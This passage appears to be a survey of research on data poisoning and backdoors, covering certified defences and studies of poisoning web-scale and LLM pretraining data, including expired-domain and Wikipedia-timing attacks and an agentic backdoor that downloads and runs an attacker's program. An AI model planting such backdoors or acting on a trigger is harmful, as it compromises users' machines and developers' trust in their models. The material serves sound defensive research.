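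The conjecture matters for defenders because Deep Partition Aggregation comes close to its limit. The method splits N examples into parts of n and trains a model on each part, which gives N/n models that are each usually right. An attacker has to corrupt a fixed fraction of these models to change the vote. If the conjecture holds for a task, no other defence can do better by more than a constant factor, and larger gains have to come from learners that need fewer examples. The measurement example is not evidence against voting, because counting measurements amounts to a vote among models that each see one example.

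Wang and colleagues tested this advice by applying a standard set of random distortions to the training images. On CIFAR-10, models then reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the defender could split the training data into twice as many parts. The vote could withstand roughly twice as many changes at similar certified accuracy, and more than three times as many on a set of German traffic signs.

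### From averages to large models

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can make a large model both highly accurate and secure. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade, so developers who want more text use text written by strangers. These people also disagree with one another. Some would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams, and collecting more text from each of them won't resolve the disagreement.

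The next step in the argument is that a method able to protect every learning problem would also have to protect averages. Gradient descent averages gradients at every step, and in the simplest learning problems the solution is itself an average. If each user n holds a vector xₙ and the loss is Σ‖θ − xₙ‖², the best θ is the average of the vectors.

There is a firm limit on how well any method can do that. If every vector lies within a distance Δ of zero and f of the N users are attackers, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than

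Δ · f/(N − f)

The proof is the same as for the bound f/(n − 2f), except that it measures disagreement by the greatest possible distance instead of the variance. If 999 users send −Δ and one sends +Δ, the attacker could be the user who sent +Δ or one of the other 999. The honest averages in these two cases are 2Δ/999 apart, so any estimate is off by at least Δ/999 in one of them.

The number of parameters enters through Δ. A vector with d entries, each around 1 in size, has a length of about √d. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, for which no rule can guarantee a squared error below a million. Spread evenly over the parameters, that is an error of only 0.001 in each.

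The example also assumes an unusual kind of disagreement, with a difference of 2√d in a single direction. Honest vectors typically reach a length of √d by differing a little in every direction. When the variation is spread evenly, robust methods can do much better. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite 2016 work by Diakonikolas and others, who estimated averages from poisoned data with an error that depends on the share of poison but not on the dimension.

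Those methods need a number of vectors that grows with d, as does any accurate estimate of a d-dimensional average, and they can take too long to compute. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) rules out methods whose running time grows as d² or faster. For a million parameters, that means at least a trillion operations per update. The paper also warns that faster rules with very loose guarantees have let real attacks through in federated learning.

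The result about averages is better supported than the conclusion drawn from it about useful models. The impossibility applies to a method that has to work for every learning problem, but a developer needs one that works for a particular problem. An error in the parameters also matters only if it changes what the model does. If one user in a thousand gives the same false answer to a common question, the average probability of that answer rises by about a tenth of a percentage point, which rarely changes the most likely answer. But if only attackers write about an obscure company, they supply all the training data about it. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about rare topics than about a model's general usefulness.

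El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be safe when the data is homogeneous and most users are honest. If every honest user has plenty of data from the same source, the honest gradients nearly coincide, so attackers can't deviate far from them without being noticed. They consider this assumption "dangerously unrealistic" for language models, but note that people usually agree on what a photograph shows. They also recommend checking that each account belongs to a different real person, which would make f smaller but leave the bound unchanged.

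### When honest gradients point everywhere

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, replaced the general worry about dimension with a theorem about two specific models, linear and logistic regression. The model has D parameters and trains on H honest and P poisoned examples. At each step, the training program combines the gradients of all the examples using either the geometric median or an average of clipped gradients. The honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose D is at least 1,024 and

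D ≥ 169 · H²/P²  and  H ≥ 6,272 · D · ln D

Then, for any model an attacker chooses, the attacker can with probability at least 1 − 2/D find P examples that make it a stationary point. At a stationary point the update to the parameters is zero, so training that reaches it stops there.

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√D in size, or 0.001 for a million parameters. In linear and logistic regression, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so the honest gradients point in nearly random directions and largely cancel. Hoang proved that if each is scaled to length 1, their sum is very likely no longer than 13H/√D.

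For linear regression, the attacker can draw inputs in the same way as the honest ones and label them with the desired model's answers. At that model, the poisoned examples have no error, so their gradients are zero. Every vector pulls on the geometric median with force 1, whatever its distance. With P gradients at zero, the median stays at zero as long as the honest gradients' combined pull is no more than P. That holds if 13H/√D ≤ P, or equivalently D ≥ 169H²/P².

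With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that secure training requires a model no larger than this. But at that size, the theorem's other condition requires about 1.5 × 10¹¹ honest examples, or 90,000 for each parameter. Hoang offers an alternative to this condition for larger models, P ≥ 728√(H · ln D), but at the same poisoning rate it still requires more than 75 billion honest examples. The theorem therefore does not apply to a model with 1.7 million parameters and a million training examples. The constants come from the proof and may be much larger than necessary. The theorem also does not establish that smaller models are safe.

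A bigger gap is that Hoang proves the attacker's model is a stationary point but doesn't prove that training reaches it. In linear regression without noise, the true model is also a stationary point of the geometric median, because all the honest gradients are zero there and they outnumber the poisoned ones. Away from the attacker's model, the gradients of the simple poison are as scattered as the honest ones, and at 1% poisoning there are only a hundredth as many. The proof doesn't show why training would reach the attacker's model instead of the true one.

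Hoang's experiments suggest that the danger extends to two defences the theorem doesn't cover, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. With 5,000 honest examples, the error first fell and then rose as the number of parameters grew, until the trained model did worse than one with every parameter set to zero. For linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned inputs among 5,002 did serious damage. With more poison, the best model had fewer parameters. MNIST and a similar set of clothing images gave the same pattern with at most 1% poison. However, the attackers in these experiments sent corrupted gradients, not data. Hoang justifies this by proving that, in linear and logistic regression, any given gradient can be produced by some example, provided that inputs can take any value.

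Hoang expects something similar for neural networks, with a threshold that grows with the number of classes, but argues this only informally. Hoang thinks the real threshold would be higher, because a network's gradients don't point evenly in all directions and some malicious gradients may not correspond to any image. An attacker who can change only labels is weaker by a factor of about √D in Hoang's estimate, because the inputs determine which way the gradients point.

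The practical advice is to train fewer parameters when the data may be poisoned, for example by freezing most of a pretrained network and training only a small last layer. This would often also reduce the number of examples the task needs, which raises the lethal dose in Wang and colleagues' conjecture. The frozen layers would have to come from a trustworthy source.

### Backdoors that no test can find

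Whoever trains a model can tamper with it in ways that an outsider who only poisons data can't. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal.

One version uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans. The trainer adds a component that reads the pounds in an applicant's figures as a message and the pence as a signature. The model approves the loan if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves like the original model. The trainer can then sell approvals by telling applicants which pence to enter. The bank can test as many applications as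 it likes, but to find one on which the altered model differs from the original, it would have to forge a signature.

The method works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can only query the model. Someone who can read the parameters might notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built another backdoor for a narrower class of models, which compute a large number of random features of the input and then learn how to weight them. The trainer draws the features from a distribution that contains a hidden pattern but looks random to anyone without the key. They proved that this backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the architecture, the parameters and the training data. The trainer can use the prescribed data and algorithm, and needs to control only the random numbers. An auditor would therefore also have to check where those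 numbers came from.

None of the certificates against data poisoning applies here, because the training data is clean. But a user may be able to get rid of a backdoor without finding it. In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues described ways to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model outputs it for every input except 7, where it outputs 0. A user who wants the answer for 7 can avoid entering that trigger by picking a random number, say 40, and running the model on 47 and 40 instead. The outputs are 141 and 120, and their difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. Repeating this with other random numbers guards against the occasional wrong answer.

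The user doesn't need to see the model's parameters or know whether it has a backdoor. But the model must be right on most random inputs, and the true answers must be close to a function that allows this kind of reconstruction, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The method doesn't carry over to ordinary image recognition, because adding two photographs of cats doesn't produce a photograph whose label can be used to work out the labels of the originals.

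## Calculating the effect of poison on a whole training run, from 2024

Voting requires many models, and added noise makes each model less accurate. In 2024 Sosnin and colleagues proposed certifying a single model, trained in nearly the ordinary way, by calculating lower and upper limits on each of its parameters during training. The two limits are equal at the start because the attacker can't influence the initial parameters.

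Each training step then widens the limits. The method first finds the lowest and highest gradient that each example in the batch could have, given all the parameter values still possible. It then works out how far an attacker could push the average by replacing n of the b examples. If the replacements can be anything at all, the developer has to clip each entry of every gradient to between −C and C, since otherwise one example could move the average anywhere. For each parameter,

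highest average = (1/b) · (sum of the b − n largest upper limits + n·C)

lowest average = (1/b) · (sum of the b − n smallest lower limits − n·C)

Finally, the method updates the parameter's own limits, with α as the learning rate:

new lower limit = old lower limit − α · highest average

new upper limit = old upper limit − α · lowest average

If the attacker can only alter examples slightly, clipping is unnecessary. The method instead calculates how far such a change could shift each example's gradient, and adds up the n largest shifts.

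### Following one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and learns the average of its training examples, which are numbers. The gradient for an example x is θ − x, clipped to between −1 and 1. There are ten examples, all equal to 0.5, and the attacker may replace one of them. θ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

At the first step, every honest gradient is −0.5, so honest training would move θ to 0.05. If an attacker replaces one gradient with any value from −1 to 1, the sum lies between −5.5 and −3.5, and θ moves to between 0.035 and 0.055. Whatever the honest gradients are, replacing one changes the sum by at most 2, so it changes θ by at most 0.1 × 2/10 = 0.02.

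At the second step, the honest gradients are uncertain too. They depend on θ, so each could be anywhere from −0.465 to −0.445. The highest possible average combines nine gradients of −0.445 with a poisoned one of 1, and the lowest combines nine of −0.465 with a poisoned one of −1. The new limits are 0.065 and 0.107. Continuing in this way gives:

| After step | What an attacker can really reach | What the method calculates |
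|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 to 0.055 | 0.035 to 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.067 to 0.105 | 0.065 to 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.237 to 0.373 | 0.153 to 0.457 |
| 20 | 0.330 to 0.518 | −0.087 to 0.936 |

By step 20, more than four-fifths of the calculated width is an artefact. In real training, a higher θ produces a higher gradient, which pulls θ back down. The calculation ignores this connection and combines the highest θ with the lowest gradient, which occurs only when θ is at its lowest. Each step of real training changes a width of w to 0.91w + 0.02, which levels off at about 0.22, but the calculation changes it to 1.09w + 0.02, which keeps growing. After 28 steps, the limits on the honest gradients have reached −1 and 1, and from then on the calculated interval widens as fast as it would if all ten examples were poisoned.

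A larger batch limits the effect of a replaced example in the first step. In a batch of 100, one replaced example can move the parameter by at most 0.002 in that step, but the calculated width still grows by about 10% per step afterwards. This is why Sosnin and colleagues often need larger batches and fewer passes through the data than developers normally use.

### Bounds for real networks

The limits are looser still for a network with many parameters, because the method assumes for each parameter that the attacker poisons the n examples most harmful to it, and these usually differ between parameters. The limits also tend to loosen exponentially with depth, because they have to be carried through every layer. Sosnin and colleagues reduce this loosening by also calculating linear bounds, which preserve some of the relationships between neurons, and keeping whichever limit is tighter.

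Their most informative test used scans of the retina. They trained a small image network to tell healthy scans from diseased ones, leaving out scans that showed drusen (deposits under the retina). They then retrained its last layers with the drusen scans included, assuming that an attacker might have mislabelled some of them. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half with drusen. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch. Beyond that, the certificate no longer shows that using the new scans is better than ignoring them.

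The interval method never certified more than Deep Partition Aggregation in a test with flipped labels on MNIST. Deep Partition Aggregation trained 3,000 models, whereas the interval method trained one, on images reduced to 32 numbers each, in only three steps that each used all 60,000 images. The interval calculations usually less than doubled the time per step, but on the retinal scans they raised it from 0.10 to 0.96 seconds.

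The certificate covers attackers who watch the model and choose new poison for every batch, because it is calculated from the worst case at each step. It holds only if the initial parameters and the order of the examples are fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker whose insertions push later examples into different batches. Some systems keep learning from their users and have no last step at which to compute limits. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) bound the average long-run harm to such systems in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, but they have worked out the bound only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers.

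### Deleted records and private answers

Abstract Gradient Training, the framework that Sosnin and colleagues set out in November 2025, uses the same calculation for poisoning as for working out how a model would change if training records were deleted or substituted.

Deletion matters because European law gives people a right to have their data erased, and retraining a large model after every request is expensive. Earlier methods of certified "unlearning" limit how far the model's parameters are from those of a retrained model, but this doesn't directly show whether any prediction would differ. With Abstract Gradient Training, a company can prove that removing any n records would leave a given prediction unchanged. It could then keep giving that answer without retraining, though the model would still contain traces of the deleted records.

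A certificate against substitution can reduce the noise needed for privacy. A service can hide whether someone's record was in the training data by adding noise to its answers, usually enough to cover the largest change that one record could cause in any data set. It needs less if it can prove that replacing any n records in its actual data would leave an answer the same. The amount of noise must not jump when one record changes, because the jump would itself reveal information. Sosnin and colleagues therefore use smooth sensitivity, a technique from 2007, in which the assumed effect of one record on a yes-or-no answer shrinks gradually as n grows, to at most e^(−βn), where β depends on the privacy required. With β = 0.1 and a certificate for 20 replacements, this limit is 14% of the effect usually assumed.

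The framework also allows more precise descriptions of the possible parameters than separate intervals, though these take more computing. A polytope, a shape with flat faces, can represent the fact that two parameters tend to rise together, and whole-number variables can represent whether each neuron is on or off.

### Solving each step exactly

*MIBP-Cert*, by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, removes the slack within each step. It writes the whole step as a set of equations, from the training inputs through the loss and the gradients to the new parameters. An optimisation program then finds the true minimum and maximum of each new parameter. Because θ is the same variable wherever it appears, the program can't combine a high θ with a gradient that only a low θ produces. In the one-parameter example, this would give the attacker's exact range at every step.

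With several parameters, the limits are still somewhat looser than necessary, because after each step the method keeps only the separate minimum and maximum of each parameter, discarding information about which combinations were possible. The argument that the limits won't grow uncontrollably assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, though Lorenz and colleagues saw no such growth in their experiments.

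They compared the method with that of Sosnin and colleagues and with FullCert, their own earlier interval method. The data set, Two Moons, consists of points in two interlocking half-circles, and the attacker could move every training point slightly. Certified accuracy was:

| Largest change to each coordinate | Sosnin and colleagues | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
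| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

As the permitted change grew from 0.0001 to 0.01, the method of Sosnin and colleagues lost 15 points and MIBP-Cert lost two, so most of the damage the interval methods allowed for was impossible. On a standard set of breast cancer measurements, MIBP-Cert certified 51% of test cases at the largest change tested, while FullCert certified 38%.

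The guarantee is deterministic and sound, and it can cover unusual kinds of uncertainty. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 people over 50, some of whom had declined to answer questions about their mental health. Whatever the missing answers in the training data were, 98.6% of the model's predictions would have been the same. When the researchers instead allowed for people having rated their mental health one grade too high, the figure was 91.5%.

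The amount of computation required limits the method to small networks. A network with 1,000 parameters would require solving 2,000 optimisation problems at every step. For each problem, the program may have to consider separate cases for a neuron being on or off, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. For the first two steps of one training run, the program explored four branches with ten examples per batch and a permitted change of 0.01, but 174,552 branches with 100 examples and a change of 0.1.

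### The whole run as one problem

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, published in February 2026, eliminates the remaining slack by putting every training step and the final test into a single mixed-integer program. Any poisoned data set the solver finds is a real attack, so the most damaging one found so far gives a lower limit on the worst-case damage. The solver also proves an upper limit on the damage from any attack. When the two limits meet, the certificate is complete as well as sound. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

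The experiments used linear models with about ten parameters, with a limit of one hour on eight processor threads for each problem. One model was trained on 80 flowers to distinguish two species of iris, and the attacker could replace up to eight of the flowers. Another was trained on 320 patients' records to predict the progress of diabetes, and the attacker could alter the labels on 50 of them. The best attack on the diabetes model made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. On 100 points arranged in half-moons, the program proved the worst case only when the attacker could flip five labels or fewer.

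Some of these problems are small enough that brute force also works. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100, and Sosnin and colleagues added a search program that can retrain the tiny model for every choice. It found strong attacks quickly, which substantially cut the time needed to prove that no attack did more damage. Tighter equations also sped up the proof of the upper limit, but they led to hardly any better attacks.

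These results give the clearest evidence of how much of the gap between attacks and certificates comes from loose bounds. Sosnin and colleagues had earlier tried simple attacks on networks that predict household electricity use, and the poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one, far inside the calculated limits. This could have meant that the limits were loose or the attacks were weak. On the half-moons with up to five flipped labels, the exact method resolves this, because its best attack and its certificate agree. The existing incomplete methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting of the 2026 experiments. So where the exact method finished, the looser methods had failed to certify any of the accuracy that remained under the worst attack.

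The gap is probably smaller on larger data sets. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the 0% to the small size of these data sets, where each poisoned example has more influence than in the tests for which the interval methods were designed. On Two Moons, where every point could move but only slightly, the interval methods still certified about 70%. Nobody has an exact answer for a network with even a few thousand parameters, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from loose bounds in models of practical size.

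### Barriers learned from poisoned runs

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, reached much larger networks by accepting a weaker kind of guarantee. They borrowed the idea of a barrier certificate from control theory, where engineers use it to prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state. Here the state is the full list of parameters, and a state is unsafe if the model's accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. A barrier is a function B of the parameters that meets three conditions:

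- B is zero or less at every possible starting point.
- B is above zero at every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or less before a training step, it is still zero or less afterwards, whatever poison the attacker uses within the budget.

Training then starts on the safe side of the barrier and no step can cross it, so the finished model is safe. The proof doesn't need limits on individual parameters, so it avoids the growing intervals.

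Finding such a function for millions of parameters is infeasible, so Taheri and colleagues train a second neural network to act as B. They poison the training data with known attacks at many strengths, train the model each time, and fit B to the starting and finished parameters. They then check the conditions on N new poisoned runs. If B passes every check, they can say with confidence 1 − β that the chance of a violation in another run of the same kind is at most ε, where

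(1 − ε)^N = β

With 1,800 runs and 99.99% confidence, ε is about 0.5%.

On MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, the attacker could change every pixel of every training image. Taheri and colleagues certified an accuracy of 80% for a network with about 1.2 million parameters when each pixel could change by up to 0.16. In their sampled runs, accuracy held for changes of up to 0.18. They also certified networks with about 11 million parameters. One, trained to recognise house numbers, kept an accuracy of 75% when the attacker could change 90% of its training images, each by a distance of 0.92. Another kept 70% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change a fifth of the images, each by a distance of 0.52.

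The CIFAR-10 result used 2,000 poisoned runs to fit the barrier and 600 to check it, with ε at 1.5%. Taheri and colleagues report a running time of 81 minutes on four powerful graphics processors. If that includes all 2,600 runs, they averaged about two seconds each, far less than developers normally spend training such a network.

The theorem that Taheri and colleagues prove is about a typical run among those they know how to generate, although they describe their certificates as covering the worst case. The runs came from three existing types of attack, and a new attack could behave differently. Even a violation rate of 1.5% may be too high, because an attacker can search for the rare data set that crosses the barrier instead of drawing one at random. Bagging also has a small chance of error, but that chance comes from the defender's random draws and is the same whatever the attacker does.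 On MNIST, Taheri and colleagues certified 80% accuracy for backdoor changes of up to 0.15, against 0.10 for RAB, but this comparison favours the barrier method because RAB's certificate applies to every attack within its budget.

In *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Taheri and Zamani extended the barrier method to account for randomness in training. The interval and exact methods instead fix the starting parameters and the order of the data. Taheri and Zamani tested their certificate on the same three collections of images. The guarantee is again statistical and rests on a sample of training runs, so a developer must be able to train the model many times.

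## Poisoned web text and large language models, from 2023

Taheri and colleagues could train a small image network 2,600 times to certify it, but the developer of a large language model may be able to afford only one full training run. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using far less data, which the developer usually selects more carefully. Pretraining is easier for an outsider to poison because anyone can publish on the web, but the poisoned text has to get past the developer's filters, and its effect on the model has to survive post-training.

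### How outsiders can reach the data

Most earlier papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on data sets that people use and found two cheap ways to alter them.

An attacker can poison training data by buying expired domains. Collections of captioned images are often too large to distribute, or too risky under copyright law, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and replace the images. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.7% were on expired domains, and control of 0.01% of the images would have cost at most $60 a year. Newer lists are vulnerable too, because domains can expire while a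 list is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues bought a few of these domains, served no images from them, and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 of the 400 million images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time, even though the attacker couldn't edit any captions.

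The other method targets Wikipedia, which asks people who want its text to download periodic snapshots. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained at the moment of copying. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land shortly before the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles, and between 1% and 25% of articles in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and the estimate ignores the bans and rate limits that would probably stop anyone from editing on that scale.

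Wikipedia may also matter less than it used to. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset used to train the OLMo 3 language models. Altering 6.5% of the Wikipedia documents would therefore affect about 0.004% of the dataset's documents, though some developers give Wikipedia extra weight.

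Graf and colleagues studied public comments instead, which let an attacker add text to other people's pages. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced them with their own in stored copies of the pages. The software that extracts a page's text kept 72% of the replacement comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed Dolma 3's filters for language, quality and similar properties. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. The number could be higher because some sites block automated comments, and it could differ for developers who use other filters.

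Some kinds of poison are easier to remove than others. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

### Backdoors that outlast post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist through both stages.

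They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. Since an outsider wouldn't know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, the documents used the conventions of five other models. Each attack had its own set of models:

| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after post-training |
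|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish when it sees a trigger | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Reveals its private instructions when it sees a trigger | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Belief manipulation | Favours a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
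| Jailbreaking | Obeys harmful requests when it sees a trigger | No measurable loss of safety |

Without the trigger, the models poisoned to write gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones, so a developer's usual tests would have missed the backdoor. This attack persisted when Zhang and colleagues cut the poison to 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens out of 100 billion.

The jailbreaking result surprised Zhang and colleagues, because Hubinger and colleagues had found earlier in 2024 that safety training failed to remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning. They suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the data set used for the original OLMo models, were too weak to learn the behaviour. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. To find out what happens at full scale, the researchers suggest that developers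 plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check which ones survive.

### A number of documents instead of a percentage

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the amount of poisoned text needed grows with the training set. At 0.1%, poisoning a set of 260 billion tokens takes 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether attackers need to add more poisoned text as training sets grow.

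The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

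Souly and colleagues detected gibberish using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the effect changed little despite this more than twentyfold drop.

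A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

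This makes sense if the trigger never occurs in clean text. Adding more clean text then gives the model no examples of how to respond to the trigger, so all of those examples come from the attacker. Wang and Feizi saw something similar in image networks, where some backdoors seemed to need a minimum number of poisoned images and not just a minimum share. But clean text can still weaken a backdoor. In the German experiment, further training on clean data did so slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

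Results from Graf and colleagues suggest that the amount of poison also matters more than its share when there is no trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The smallest model saw about 2.6 million poisoned tokens at a share of 0.1%, and a model with 709 million parameters saw about 2.8 million at 0.01%. Before post-training, their preference for the favoured company rose by 18.6 and 17.6 percentage points respectively. With a tenth as much poison, the increases were 9.5 and 11.1 points.

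The figure of 250 documents applies to simple behaviour in models that had not gone through post-training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such a small amount of poison would persist. Their documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues inserted averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much text.

### A backdoor that runs commands

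Many language models now work as agents that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, which makes a backdoor more dangerous. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such an agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can replace the program at any time, so they don't have to decide what harm to do when the model is trained.

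The researchers trained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% were poison. Post-training used only clean data. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

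Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other was a type of file path that occurs naturally on the target's own machines, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after the model is deployed. For each of about 1,000 test requests, they sampled 32 answers and looked for the attacker's command. With the more successful of two ways of writing the poison, the results after all post-training were:

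| Parameters | File path, any of 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate is a better guide to the outcome of a single request, and it is still about 50% for the largest model and the file path. Another language model judged that 98.5% of the commands in the file-path tests would have worked as written.

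Each figure is an average of three training runs, which often differed widely. For the file path, the 32-try rate ranged from 0.5% to 31% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 24% to 84% at 1.7 billion, and from 88% to 97% at 4 billion.

The backdoor was often invisible before post-training. With the file path, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 30% of requests after pretraining and 92% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the model first had to learn the format in which users make requests. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed little. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. After post-training, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples on harmless requests.

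Part of the difference between the two triggers may come from the test requests. Those containing the file path asked the agent to set something up, and downloading a program is a natural step in doing that. The requests used with the rare string excluded downloads and installations. The harmless requests were also general command-line tasks, so it is unclear how a poisoned model would respond to a set-up request with an unrelated path.

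### Stating a rule or acting it out

Hu and colleagues used two kinds of poisoned documents. Some resembled those of Zhang and colleagues, imitating conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system is supposed to work. A language model wrote both kinds, varying the topic and style so that the only constant was the link between trigger and command.

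Stating the rule in prose worked far better than imitating conversations. For the file path at 4 billion parameters, the 32-try rate after post-training was 92.7% with stated rules and 3.2% with imitated conversations. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitated conversation teaches the model a habit of responding, which later training on real conversations can overwrite. The model may instead learn a stated rule as a fact, which nothing in clean post-training corrects.

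They didn't test this explanation directly. The prose documents also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the conversations, so greater variety may account for some of the gap. But the result is bad news for developers who hoped to filter out poison by searching for text that looks like an assistant conversation.

### Does a larger model need more poison?

The four studies of pretraining seem to disagree about model size, but they kept different things constant:

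| Study | Training tokens | Amount of poison | Behaviour | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Same for every size | Same share and amount | Four attacks, after post-training | Stronger for context extraction, otherwise no clear pattern |
| Souly and colleagues | More for larger models | Same number of documents | Gibberish, before post-training | About the same |
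| Graf and colleagues | More for larger models | Same share | Preference for a company, after fine-tuning | Weaker |
| Hu and colleagues | Same for every size | Same share and amount | Running a command, after post-training | Stronger |

Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main experiments on the same clean text and the same poison, about 500,000 documents. These experiments therefore measure only the effect of model size. They can't show whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough as the training set grows.

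A few extra runs by Hu and colleagues, one for each setting, bear on that question. They trained the models on 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens, depending on their size, and with 250 poisoned documents the models never produced the command after post-training. These documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. With 2,500, the 32-try rate was between zero and 1.4%. Getting a model to produce a command after post-training seems to take much more poison than getting it to produce gibberish.

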